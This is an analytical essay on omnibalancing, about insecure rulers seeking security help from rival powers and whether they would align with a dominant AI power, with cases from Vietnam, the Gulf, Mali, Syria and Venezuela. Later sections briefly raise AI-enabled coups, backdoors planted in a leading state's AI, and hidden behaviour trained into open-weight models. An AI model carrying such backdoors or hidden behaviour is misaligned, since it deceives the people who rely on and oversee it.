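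The United States works mainly with Vietnam's defence ministry and coast guard, while China works with its police and security services, at a higher level and much more often than the United States does. Tô Lâm, who became Vietnam's top leader in 2024, had previously run the public security ministry.

*Security without Exclusivity* (Greitens and Kardon 2025) uses the term "hybrid alignment" for cases where a government takes external defence from one great power and internal security help from its rival. One of its examples is the United Arab Emirates, where American forces operate from Al Dhafra air base near Abu Dhabi while the government has expanded its cooperation with China on internal security. Hungary did something similar as a member of NATO. *Playing Both Sides of the U.S.-Chinese Rivalry* (Greitens and Kardon 2024) describes a February 2024 visit to Budapest by Wang Xiaohong, China's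 minister of public security, who agreed with the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, to cooperate on policing and counterterrorism.

Each power tolerates a ruler who also takes help from the other because it is weak at providing what the other offers. During the Cold War, Moscow and Washington each supplied both kinds of help, so a ruler who changed sides usually had to give up his old patron entirely, as Mengistu did.

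Closer ties with Washington may even increase the demand for Chinese help. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Does China’s Growing Security Outreach Matter*, Greitens and Kardon reason that an authoritarian government may want American ships and aircraft but fear the students, charities and political ideas that come with closer ties, and can turn to China for help controlling them. The order of events in Vietnam in 2023 fits this, although Chinese and Vietnamese police had been cooperating for many years before Biden's visit.

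Taking security help from both the United States and China could also make a ruler less safe. If the Americans strengthen his army while the Chinese strengthen his police, he ends up with two strong forces that have different foreign backers. Greitens and Kardon warn that rivalry between the two forces could raise the risk of a coup, but they give no example of one that started this way.

### Omnibalancing or hedging?

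Greitens and Kardon distinguish hybrid alignment from omnibalancing because the ruler does not have to choose a side. The difference may be smaller than they suggest. David expected a ruler to consider all the threats to his rule together, and using the best available partner against each threat is a sensible way to do that, if the partners allow it.

Another explanation is hedging, which Kuik (2022), in *Hedging In Non-Traditional Security*, defines as a search for insurance. A hedging state avoids commitments it cannot reverse, spreads its ties among several powers and keeps a fallback. Kuik applies the idea to Vietnam's cooperation with both powers on disaster relief. A government could hedge without fearing its own people.

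A hedging government seeks some of the same help from rival powers, so that losing one partner does not leave it exposed. Vietnam does this in defence. The United States helps its coast guard, while Mokry records joint military exercises with China, and the Vietnamese and Chinese coast guards have patrolled the Gulf of Tonkin together since 2006. But China also helps Vietnam guard against colour revolutions, and the United States provides no equivalent. A government seeking only insurance would not rely so heavily on one power for something so sensitive. Hedging therefore explains Vietnam's defence policy better than its internal security policy.

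The best test would come if one of the powers demanded that rulers align with it alone. Suppose the ruler in the earlier model, who faces a yearly risk of 15% at home and 2% abroad, can choose either China or the United States as his patron. China would halve his domestic risk but raise his foreign risk to 5%. The United States would leave his domestic risk unchanged but cut his foreign risk to 1%.

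| Chance of lasting the year | China only | United States only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler with a 15% risk at home | 87.9% | 84.2% | 90.7% |
| Ruler with a 3% risk at home | 93.6% | 96.0% | 96.5% |

The last column assumes that American help would keep the foreign risk at 2% despite the tie with China. Both rulers prefer to have both patrons, so one can infer little about what they fear from hybrid alignment. If they had to choose, the first would keep China and the second the United States.

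The United Arab Emirates has faced a partial version of this choice. In 2024 G42, an Emirati AI company, said it was leaving its Chinese investments and moving towards Western markets, which Middle East Policy's *East or West* attributes to American pressure. The Emirati government has little organised opposition, so the model would expect it to favour Washington. But the case is only a partial test, because the government gave up commercial ties and Washington did not make it end its police cooperation with China. Vietnam has not had to choose. Lê and Trần (2026), in *Geopolitical Chessboard*, advise Washington to support Vietnam's neutrality rather than press it to take sides, because they think an independent Vietnam limits Chinese influence. If Washington follows this advice, Vietnam may never face the choice.

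### American guarantees and American computing

On 9 September 2025 Israel, an American partner, bombed a meeting of Hamas officials in Qatar, a country under American protection that hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East. Eight days later Saudi Arabia and Pakistan signed a defence pact in which each promised to treat an attack on the other as an attack on itself.

Washington then offered the Gulf rulers more protection. President Trump issued an order declaring that the United States would regard an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security. In November he and the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, signed a strategic defence agreement. The Senate has not approved either as a treaty, so a later president could drop them.

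The order on Qatar covers armed attack but does not promise to protect the emir from his own subjects. Ronald Reagan went further in 1981, two years after the Shah fell, when he said he would not permit Saudi Arabia to become another Iran.

The Gulf governments have paid for American favour mainly with money. In March 2025 the United Arab Emirates pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, though such pledges often include projects that investors would have carried out anyway. In May the Emirati and American governments announced a planned five-gigawatt AI data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Under the agreement, the Emiratis must also finance or build American data centres at least as large. In November the US Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced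 AI chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

Trump extended the idea to other countries in July 2025, when he ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity and applications for fields such as education, health care, farming, transport and software engineering. The government can help finance the packages it selects. One stated aim of the order is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

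None of this is surveillance equipment, and most of the computing power will serve businesses, many of them foreign. Counting a data centre as help with repression because its owner is an autocrat would be misleading. The ruler gains income, prestige and a reason for Washington to care about his country. These may help him stay in power, but a profitable port would help him too.

The separation is not complete, because the same chips can run software that analyses camera footage or intercepted messages. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that American officials believed ToTok, a messaging app with links to G42, was a spying tool for the Emirati government, which its makers denied. American export rules are mainly meant to keep chips and technology away from China, and do much less to control how a friendly government treats its own citizens.

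A data centre may also need protection itself. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at the Gulf states that host American forces. Drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. American-made defences stopped many of the missiles, and the monarchies kept power. But the monarchies were in danger partly because the United States, their protector, had gone to war and had bases on their land.

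Washington has occasionally tried to help a leader against his domestic rivals too. In October 2025 it offered Argentina a $20 billion currency line shortly before midterm elections, and Trump warned that American generosity depended on a victory for President Javier Milei's side, which won. Trump also endorsed Orbán, who had friendly relations with Moscow and his police agreement with Beijing, but Orbán lost Hungary's election in April 2026.

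### Russian guards for African juntas

Russia offers some rulers armed men to guard them personally, which China and the United States rarely do. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, began working in the Central African Republic in 2018. Its men guarded President Faustin-Archange Touadéra, and a Russian became his national security adviser. When rebels advanced on the capital around the start of 2021, Wagner fighters and Rwandan troops drove them back.

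Mali's junta hired Wagner in late 2021, reportedly for about $10 million a month, and French troops left the following year. Burkina Faso and Niger, where officers also seized power, then expelled French forces and received Russian ones. After Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, died in 2023, the Russian defence ministry took over much of the work through a new force, Africa Corps.

Russia has received money, access to minerals and diplomatic support. A company linked to Wagner obtained the Central African Republic's largest gold mine. In February 2023 Mali was one of seven states to vote against a United Nations resolution demanding that Russia leave Ukraine. In return, Russia vetoed the renewal of UN sanctions on people who obstructed Mali's peace agreement that August.

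This is close to the bargain David described. An officer who has just carried out a coup has good reason to fear another one. France had offered to fight jihadists but criticised the coups, so the juntas chose the partner that accepted their rule.

Russian help has worked better for the rulers than for their countries. No coup removed the juntas in Mali, Burkina Faso or Niger in 2024 or 2025, although Mali arrested dozens of soldiers over an alleged plot in August 2025. But the juntas' wars against jihadists went badly. From September 2025, jihadists linked to al-Qaeda blocked fuel supplies to Bamako, Mali's capital, and the government had to close schools for two weeks.

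In April 2026 the jihadists and Tuareg separatists attacked several Malian towns at once and killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara, a main architect of the alliance with Moscow. Russian troops withdrew from Kidal, a northern town that Wagner had helped the army capture in 2023. The junta's leader, Assimi Goïta, survived the attacks and met the Russian ambassador within days. With Western troops gone, he had few other protectors.

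Russia's war in Ukraine also limits the forces it can spare. In August 2024 the Bear Brigade, a Russian paramilitary unit, pulled about 100 men out of Burkina Faso to help drive Ukrainian troops from Russia's Kursk region.

### When protectors did not save the ruler

Bashar al-Assad of Syria had better protection than any African junta. The Russian air force saved him from likely defeat in 2015, with support on the ground from Iranian officers and fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia. Even so, rebels took Damascus on 8 December 2024, 11 days after they began an offensive towards Aleppo.

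Russian aircraft bombed the Syrian rebels but did not stop them. Most of Russia's forces were busy in Ukraine, and Hezbollah had just lost much of its leadership in a war with Israel. The larger problem was that Assad's own soldiers would not fight. He raised career soldiers' pay by 50 percent, but only four days before he fled to Moscow.

Assad also refused a concession that David's theory would recommend. Turkey supported some of the rebel forces and had influence over others. During 2024 its president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, repeatedly offered to meet Assad, who insisted that Turkish troops leave northern Syria first. Assad may have thought his patrons made a deal unnecessary, in which case their protection had made him less careful.

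Russian help probably kept him in office for nine more years, so his fall does not show that it was useless. The help shrank because of Russia's own troubles, as Moscow's help to its clients did around 1990.

In January 2025, Iran's leaders signed a strategic partnership treaty with Russia that did not commit either country to defend the other. Israel and the United States bombed Iran that June, and Russia and China condemned the attacks but did not intervene. In January 2026, Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters and kept the regime in power. Seven weeks later, on the first day of a new war, an air strike killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader. Senior clerics replaced him with his son Mojtaba.

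Iran is one of three countries with which Mokry finds deep Chinese cooperation on regime security. This cooperation covered policing and surveillance, so it did not protect Iran from air attack. It may have helped against the protesters, but how much is unclear because Iran already had large and loyal security forces.

Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela had Russian air-defence weapons, Chinese loans and Cuban bodyguards. On 2 January 2026 he received a Chinese envoy in Caracas. Early the next morning American forces seized him and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Russia and China protested, and Cuba said 32 of its military and police personnel died in the raid.

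Maduro's patrons had for years helped protect him from what he seemed to fear most, removal by his own officers or the opposition. Omnibalancing assumes that a ruler can judge which enemy is more likely to remove him, and Maduro apparently judged wrongly.

France's record in Africa suggests that patrons have become less willing to keep rulers in office. French troops restored Gabon's president in 1964, but when the presidential guard overthrew Ali Bongo in August 2023, the French garrison there did not intervene. In Madagascar, an elite army unit joined mass protests in October 2025 and took power from President Andry Rajoelina. France did not try to keep him in office, though French radio reported that he left on a French military aircraft.

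Protection did work in Benin two months later. Soldiers announced on television on 7 December that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Nigeria sent aircraft and troops, France provided surveillance and logistical support, and the coup failed within a day. The mutineers were few and most of the army stayed loyal, which was not true for Rajoelina or Assad. Outside help seems to work best when much of the ruler's own army will still defend him.

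### Where the survivors turned

Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, had fought for years against Bashar al-Assad, Russia's client. He still went to Moscow in October 2025 to discuss relations, including Russia's bases on the Syrian coast, and visited the White House the next month. Madagascar's new military ruler, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, received Russian weapons and instructors before the end of 2025. Both men were looking for support, and neither seems to have been deterred by Russia's failure to keep Assad in power.

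Belarus, Russia's closest ally in Europe, began to improve its relations with Washington. In December 2025 President Alexander Lukashenko freed 123 prisoners, including some of his best-known opponents, and the United States lifted sanctions on Belarusian potash, a major export. Assad's fall may have encouraged him to look for a second partner, but the sanctions alone gave him a strong reason to do so. He kept his alliance with Moscow, and Russian troops and weapons remained in Belarus.

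Cuba lost its Venezuelan oil along with Maduro, and in March 2026 President Miguel Díaz-Canel confirmed that his government was talking to Washington.

Venezuela changed direction fastest. Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice-president, became acting president two days after the raid. Her government freed political prisoners and changed the oil law to attract foreign companies, as Washington wanted. Most of Maduro's officials and officers kept their positions.

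She had aligned with the country that had just attacked hers because it could do the most to remove her or to leave her in place. Her choice fits both David's theory and Walt's account of bandwagoning, since the same power threatened Venezuela and could protect her position.

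## Would insecure regimes side with a dominant AI power?

Delcy Rodríguez came to terms with Washington after American forces seized her predecessor. A state with a large and lasting lead in AI might have similar power over many governments at once, and it might also protect their rulers at home better than any earlier patron. No state has such a lead, so any answer is an inference from David's theory and from cases that only partly resemble this scenario.

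### What AI dominance would mean

A dominant AI power would be a state whose lead in AI gave it a lasting military and economic advantage over every other state. Most writers who take the idea seriously expect the lead to come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at a wide range of tasks, or from superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the most extreme version of dominance, in which the first state to build superintelligence could use threats or force to stop every other country's AI programme and so keep its lead permanently. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), expect other states to prevent this. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival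 builds superintelligence alone, and will stop it with cyberattacks or strikes on its data centres and power supply. If they are right, no state may ever become dominant.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a country could become dominant without fighting. If AI and robots could do all kinds of work, a country could use its output to build more of them. Bigger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones, so an early lead would widen. To pull away, the leader would need more than half of world output, because the other countries could otherwise trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. Forethought estimates that the US share could reach about 70 percent if AI did for America what the industrial revolution did for Britain.

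The Forethought post is openly speculative, and its main reservation is that other countries would copy the leader's technology unless a large, coordinated effort, including bans on profitable exports, prevented it. *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), by the US research organisation RAND, is similarly cautious. One of its eight scenarios, "The New '90s", has the United States well ahead of other countries. RAND describes the effects it chose to study as "perhaps unlikely but significant".

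Even a state that built AGI first would have to turn it into wealth and military strength. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that this could be unworkable or cost more than other ways of getting the same result.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would let any state dominate a nuclear-armed one. He argues that a state could never test a plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons in a single strike. The enemy could also defeat the plan with decoys, control systems isolated from outside networks, or small bombs smuggled into the attacker's cities. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and 2 percent of China's, yet Fearon thinks its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, with or without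 an ally.

Fearon's argument implies limits on dominance but doesn't rule it out, because very few insecure rulers have nuclear weapons. For those who do, such as North Korea's Kim Jong Un, the weapons protect them only against foreign armies, not against their own bodyguards.

Waltz and Walt both start from anarchy among states, but according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a decisive lead in AI could replace it with hierarchy. The dominant power could then restrain a weak ruler's neighbours, but it could also dismiss him.

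### What the ruler would gain

The surveillance systems on sale today help a ruler mainly against crowds and do little against officers who want to remove him. A dominant AI power might offer software that could monitor every call in a small country and track a few hundred officers at once, without the many informers the Stasi needed. It might also offer armed drones that could guard the palace or break up a march if soldiers refused to, as Sheikh Hasina's did.

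Fearon cites a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on "AI-enabled coups", in which a head of state, an official or the leader of an AI project creates an AI workforce loyal to him alone. They worried about people seizing power, but such a workforce would also help a ruler keep it. It would matter most to rulers like Ngo Dinh Diem, who could not fight rebels without strengthening the officers who later overthrew him.

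AI could also increase the danger at home for rulers who lack protection. Fearon expects it to help individuals and small groups run influence campaigns that destroy trust in governments, and to make biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. If opponents using AI raised the yearly risk at home for the ruler in the earlier model from 15% to 20%, he would have more reason to look for a protector.

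Protecting a ruler with software would cost a patron less than protecting him with soldiers. Russia's war in Ukraine has limited the soldiers it can spare for its African clients. Software can run in many countries at once if there are enough chips, so one power could protect dozens of rulers. Rulers might also prefer software because foreign soldiers can turn on them, as they did on the Afghan leader Hafizullah Amin, who was killed by Soviet forces after inviting Soviet soldiers to Kabul. Opponents can also point to a foreign garrison as an insult to the country, whereas few people would see a foreign data centre.

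A patron that has only given a regime access to its AI systems, and has no soldiers in the country, has staked little of its reputation there and loses little by leaving.

The ruler would also have little hope of resisting. Walt thought weak states were most likely to bandwagon when they could not affect the outcome or find allies, and a dominant AI power could put many states in that position. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a preliminary model of competition over AI, predicts that some countries will give up on building their own systems and use an ally's instead, and compares this with the history of air power. The comparison fits external defence better than internal security, because countries that rely on an ally's aircraft have rarely let that ally run their police.

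### How much risk from the supplier he could accept

Relying on a foreign power's AI adds a third risk to the earlier model, alongside *h* (enemies at home) and *f* (enemies abroad). Let *k* be the yearly risk that the supplier cuts him off or turns on him, and that he loses office as a result. If the three risks are independent, his chance of lasting the year is

(1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)(1 − *k*).

As before, the numbers are invented. By resisting, the ruler faces 15% at home and 2% abroad, and his chance is 83.3%. Suppose that siding with the dominant power cuts his risk at home to 3% and raises his risk abroad to 5%. His chance is then 0.97 × 0.95, or 92.2%, before he allows for the supplier. The limit on *k* is the value at which the two choices are equally good:

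0.9215(1 − *k*) = 0.833

*k* ≈ 9.6%

If the power only halves his risk at home, as the patron in the earlier example did, the limit falls to 5.2%. The table also covers a system that halves the risk of revolt but does nothing about coups, which is close to what surveillance can plausibly do today, and a ruler who was fairly safe to begin with. The last column shows the limit if the dominant power punishes resistance, so that a ruler who holds out faces a 10% risk abroad instead of 2%.

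| Effect of siding on his risk at home | Chance of lasting the year if *k* is zero | Limit on *k* | Limit on *k* if resistance is punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% to 10.5% (revolt halved, coups unaffected) | 85.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 15% to 7.5% | 87.9% | 5.2% | 12.9% |
| 15% to 3% | 92.2% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| 3% to 0.6% (little to fear at home) | 94.4% | He resists anyway | 7.6% |

A yearly limit of 9.6% allows a lot of risk from the supplier. Over ten years, a supplier at that limit would have a 64% chance of bringing the ruler down, if nothing else did so first. He should still accept its help, because without it his domestic enemies would have an 80% chance of doing the same.

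The last row shows when a country's alignment is informative. If resistance is dangerous enough, even a secure ruler should side with the dominant power, which is ordinary bandwagoning by a weak state. David's theory of omnibalancing makes a distinct prediction only while a country can still resist and survive. In that case, secure rulers should resist and insecure ones should side with the dominant power.

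*k* is hard to estimate from history. Moscow killed one leader and pushed out another during the 14 years of Communist rule in Afghanistan, a rate of about 14% a year, which is well above the limit. But Moscow removed no leaders in Cuba or Vietnam, and most of its clients were more like those two.

The model also treats the three risks as independent, which is probably its worst mistake. A patron is most likely to drop a ruler when he is already in trouble at home. Hosni Mubarak of Egypt had been an American client for three decades, but he resigned in 2011 after 18 days of protest, with Washington calling for a transition. If the supplier withdraws during the uprising that the ruler bought its system to survive, the system never really cut his risk at home to 3%.

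Dependence may also grow over time. A ruler who dismisses his informers because the software does their work could not quickly replace them, so losing access to the software might only inconvenience him in the second year but end his rule in the tenth.

### What a supplier can do to its customer

A company that runs a ruler's surveillance system from its own servers can shut it down and, depending on the contract, may also see what he is watching. Someone who controls the software could do worse, for example by sending an update that stops the system from recognising a particular general while the ruler goes on trusting it.

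The supplier may not fully control the system either. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* raises the possibility that a cyberattack or a single engineer could plant a backdoor in the leading state's own AI. If that state could not keep backdoors out of its own systems, its clients would have little chance of detecting them in theirs.

The best-documented withdrawal of service so far is Microsoft's from Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance. The system collected millions of Palestinian phone calls a day in Gaza and the West Bank, according to a *Guardian* report reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Microsoft opened a review. On 25 September its vice chair, Brad Smith, told employees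 in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry (Smith 2025).

Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, concluded that private companies, as well as governments, can now use "kill switches" against state surveillance. A ruler would therefore have to worry about a foreign company's employees and customers as well as its government. Protesters pressed Microsoft to cut all ties with the Israeli military, but the company did not go that far, and GeekWire reported that it would continue to sell Israel cybersecurity services.

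The cut-off did limited damage. Unit 8200 had held up to 8,000 terabytes of data in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands and moved it out soon after the *Guardian* story appeared, possibly to Amazon, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. The unit had several weeks' notice and other companies to turn to, while a customer of the only supplier might have neither. Israel's government also did not depend on the system to stay in office, so the case shows that a supplier can withdraw but gives little evidence of how that affects a ruler.

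Serbian President Aleksandar Vučić comes closer to the kind of ruler David had in mind. In December 2024, as large student-led protests against him were spreading, Amnesty International reported that Serbian police had used equipment from Cellebrite, an Israeli company, to unlock the phones of activists and journalists. In February 2025 Cellebrite said it had stopped some Serbian customers from using its products. The protests went on through the year, but Vučić stayed in power, and his police had other ways of tracking his opponents.

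Governments cut off clients too. In early March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, and the satellite company Maxar shut Ukrainian users out of an imagery service run for the American government. Washington restored the intelligence within about a week, once Ukraine had accepted its proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Withdrawing data got Washington a concession in days without military force, even from a president who was fighting an invasion and had an elected government behind him.

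These cases suggest that suppliers do use their power, usually in response to outside criticism or to extract something, and that customers survive when they have alternatives. None of the three suppliers was trying to bring down its customer.

### One supplier or two

A sole supplier could also demand more concessions, up to the point where the ruler does no better by aligning than by resisting. In the model, the ruler whose risk at home falls to 3% reaches that point when concessions raise his foreign risk to 14.1%. The concessions might be a naval base that provokes a neighbour or a vote that angers a larger state.

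A ruler would keep more of the gain if sellers competed. Forethought makes the same point about trade after AGI. A single American company could sell its AI's labour at monopoly prices, but rival companies would undercut each other, and foreign buyers might keep most of the benefit. For a ruler, though, several American companies would amount to one supplier if their government could order them all to stop supplying him.

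Moscow became less generous to its clients whenever it had less need to compete with Washington for them. A dominant AI power would have no rival competing for its clients, and it would be strong enough to need their bases and votes less.

A dominant AI power would still want some things from other countries. Forethought points out that most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so the United States would need foreign partners to make physical goods even if it led in AI. A ruler with cobalt or cheap gas would therefore have something to bargain with. A ruler who could offer only diplomatic support would have much less, and might find that nobody was offering him protection.

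With two rival AI powers, a ruler could keep the hybrid alignment that Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates have now. His supplier would also be less dangerous to him. Suppose it would cut him off in one year out of ten and he would fall each time, so that *k* is 10%. He then does slightly better by resisting. If the rival power could replace the system in time in half of those cases, *k* drops to 5%, and siding gives him 87.5%, against 83.3% for resisting. With two suppliers, insecure rulers would therefore be more willing to accept foreign protection but less obedient to the power that provided it.

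*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India gain influence between the United States and China by delaying commitments, aligning on only some issues, and acting as go-betweens on AI rules. Their influence depends partly on neither great power being able to verify the other's capabilities. If one power took a visible, lasting lead, that uncertainty would end and the go-betweens would lose much of their value. All three states are technologically capable, and their leaders have much less to fear from coups than most of the rulers David describes. A poorer, less stable government could probably hope for no more freedom of manoeuvre than they have.

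### An American leader or a Chinese one

Greitens told Congress that the leaders of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea see the United States as both a military threat and a threat to their hold on power. When Russia and China promised in February 2022 to oppose colour revolutions, they plainly had Washington in mind. If a ruler thinks the dominant power is paying his opponents, his domestic and foreign fears both give him reason to resist it.

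He could instead offer the sponsor concessions, as Samora Machel did with South Africa. That works only if the sponsor wants a change of policy rather than a change of government. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 and repaired his relations with Washington and London. When an uprising broke out in 2011, NATO aircraft bombed his forces under a United Nations mandate to protect civilians, and rebels killed him. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons. Rodríguez has fared better so far, but she was dealing with a government that had already removed the man it wanted gone.

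A dominant United States might also refuse to sell an insecure autocrat what he most wants. Forethought thinks the likeliest way for one side to outgrow the rest of the world is for America and its allies to extend their controls on AI chips and leave authoritarian countries behind. CNAS advises Washington to limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and to offer alternatives compatible with democracy. Omnibalancing predicts that insecure rulers would seek the dominant power's protection, but either policy would exclude many of them. American policy in 2025 was less strict, since it let companies in the Gulf monarchies buy large numbers of advanced chips.

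China would be an easier patron for most autocrats. Greitens expects Beijing to keep exporting tools of control when this helps the Communist Party, without imposing one model of government on its partners. Even North Korea, which trusts few foreigners, let Huawei help build and maintain the mobile network it used from 2008 to watch its people. A Chinese supplier should have a lower *k* because it does not object to how the ruler treats his opponents.

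But China's neighbours have reason to think otherwise. China armed communist rebels in Burma for years after 1949 while keeping up relations with the government they were fighting. It still has influence over armed groups along the border. An alliance of them attacked Myanmar's military rulers in October 2023, and many observers thought China had let it happen because the generals were tolerating online scam centres that targeted Chinese victims. One group captured Lashio, the junta's regional headquarters, in 2024. China closed border crossings and put pressure on the group's leaders, who handed the town back in April 2025. A power that can do this already controls part of the ruler's *h* without any AI.

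The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote in 1985 that a racketeer is someone who both creates a danger and charges for protection against it. A dominant AI power could do this more cheaply and with less chance of discovery than any earlier patron. It could spread rumours through a country's networks, leak a president's messages, and then offer him protection, and most rulers would never know whether their protector had caused the trouble.

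Distance also matters, as Walt's theory would suggest. Vietnam would have more to lose from Chinese dominance than Uganda would, and Cuba or Venezuela would have more to lose from American dominance. The same ruler might therefore side with one power and resist the other, depending as much on geography as on how each power ran its police.

### Protection without a patron

Rulers could try to avoid the problem by running an open-weight AI model themselves. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can download and keep it. The developer cannot switch it off or see what users do with it. In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

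In the model, a ruler with an independent system faces no supplier risk and keeps his foreign risk at 2%, because he has not joined anyone's camp. If his own system brought his risk at home below about 6%, he would be better off with it than even with a perfectly reliable patron who cut that risk to 3%.

A four-month lead in AI models makes little difference for many police tasks. Matching faces, transcribing calls and sorting messages did not need the newest models in 2026, and a security service could keep using last year's for a long time. Rulers can also buy the rest of the equipment from many suppliers. Beraja and colleagues found that Germany was the second-largest exporter of "smart city" systems between 2008 and 2021, with 124 deals to China's 158.

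But a four-month lag could matter much more if one state became dominant. If the relevant capability doubles every year, a leader four months ahead has about 26% more of it. If it doubles every month, as Forethought thinks output might one day, the leader has 16 times as much. An old model would still recognise faces, but it might not protect the ruler's phone from hacking by the newest model.

Open-weight models also leave a ruler dependent on outside suppliers for chips, often on foreign engineers, and on the companies that publish the models. Many of the strongest, including DeepSeek's, come from China. A company could stop publishing if its government objected or if it had a lead worth protecting. Copies he had already downloaded would keep working but fall steadily further behind newer models, and he could not be sure that nobody had trained hidden behaviour into them.

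A ruler's opponents can download the same open-weight models he does. Dissidents could use them to find weaknesses in police software, and rebels could use them to plan attacks or imitate a minister's voice. This hurts a ruler most when his officials are incompetent, because a small group of clever students may use free software better than a ministry does. Open-weight models would probably let richer and better-organised regimes, such as the Gulf monarchies, protect themselves fairly well without aligning with a dominant AI power. The weakest rulers, who have the most reason to want a patron, would find it hardest to do without one.

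### What a resisting coalition would lose

Balance-of-power theory predicts that other states will combine against a dominant AI power. In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, Walt (2026) thinks something like this has begun against the United States, for reasons other than AI. He argues that few states balanced against Washington after 1991 because it treated its allies with restraint and did not seek their territory. Inertia and cheap protection also kept them aligned with it. Since 2025, President Trump has threatened Canada, Greenland and Panama and used tariffs to extract concessions, and Walt now sees former friends reducing their dependence on the United States. His main example is Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who went to Beijing in January 2026 to announce a strategic partnership.

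Walt is defending his own theory, and in January 2026 he could point to the beginnings of a change but not to a coalition. A Taipei Times column (2026) based on the same theory predicted looser groupings, such as trade pacts, cooperation in international forums and perhaps new military alliances. Walt also admits that close allies responded slowly. Britain, South Korea and the head of NATO all tried flattery first. So did many others, some with gifts of golden crowns and luxury jets, according to ArcaMax. Because both secure and insecure governments flattered Washington, the flattery does little to show which theory is right.

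The states he expects to balance also fit David's account. Carney won an election in 2025 partly by promising to stand up to Trump. Resistance made him safer at home, just as refusing to join the coalition against Iraq had made King Hussein safer. Canadian and European leaders can retire safely after losing office, so omnibalancing doesn't imply that they would trade their country's independence for protection. Even a frightened ruler might resist if his people hated the dominant power enough.

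Insecure regimes control things that a coalition would want. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines more than half the world's cobalt, Kazakhstan produces more uranium than any other country, and Guinea is a leading exporter of bauxite, the ore of aluminium. The Gulf monarchies have oil, gas, several trillion dollars of state investments and sites with cheap power for data centres, though they are much safer at home than most African governments. Together, such states have many votes in the United Nations General Assembly, where each country has one.

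The Congo has already offered this kind of trade. Early in 2025 the M23 rebels, whom Rwanda supported, took the two largest cities in the east. President Félix Tshisekedi offered the United States access to minerals in return for security help. The two governments signed a partnership in Washington on 4 December, alongside a peace accord between the Congo and Rwanda. Within a week the rebels had taken another city, Uvira. They then said they would leave because American mediators had asked them to. The partnership gave Tshisekedi only weak military protection, but it was still worth something to him, and it gave a leading AI power a stronger claim on a mineral that its rivals need too.

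How much defections by insecure regimes would hurt a coalition against the leading AI power depends on how close the two sides are in output. Suppose the leader has 40% of world output and everyone else has 60%. By Forethought's reasoning, the others could still keep up by trading among themselves. If insecure regimes with 12% of world output then joined the leader, its side would have 52% and could pull away. If the leader started at 25%, the same defections would bring its side to only 37% and change little.

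Poor clients would add even less to this sum. The Congo produces less than a tenth of one percent of world economic output, so losing its cobalt would hurt a coalition far more than losing the rest of its economy. The coalition could look for substitutes. Opening a new mine takes years, but a few engineers may be enough to design a battery without cobalt. Gulf money and energy would be harder to replace.

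The strongest potential resisters are mostly not insecure in David's sense. Against a dominant China they would be the United States, Japan, India and the larger European states, whose leaders fear elections far more than coups. Most of the essential steps in making advanced chips also take place in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Against a dominant America, the main resisters would include China and Russia, whose rulers do fear their own people. But these rulers have large security forces and nuclear weapons, and they regard Washington as a sponsor of their domestic enemies, so they also have reason to resist. Omnibalancing would therefore draw some peripheral suppliers and supporters away from a coalition, but probably few of its leading members.

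That could change if the dominant power made secure governments insecure. Fearon expects AI to make subversion easier even without a state behind it, and a dominant power that wanted to break up a coalition could concentrate on its most divided members. Where politics is bitter enough, an opposition party could seek the dominant power's help in winning office, as Drezner has feared could happen in the United States. A coalition can also fail without any member changing sides, because vulnerable governments, as Schweller describes them, tend to do too little about foreign dangers.

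Governments that feel safe can also wait. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to build resilience and keep its options open instead of trying to win the race to AGI. A middling European state could do much the same. A ruler with a 15% chance each year of losing power to domestic rivals has less than an even chance of lasting five years, and would find it hard to refuse protection now just because the supplier might betray him later.
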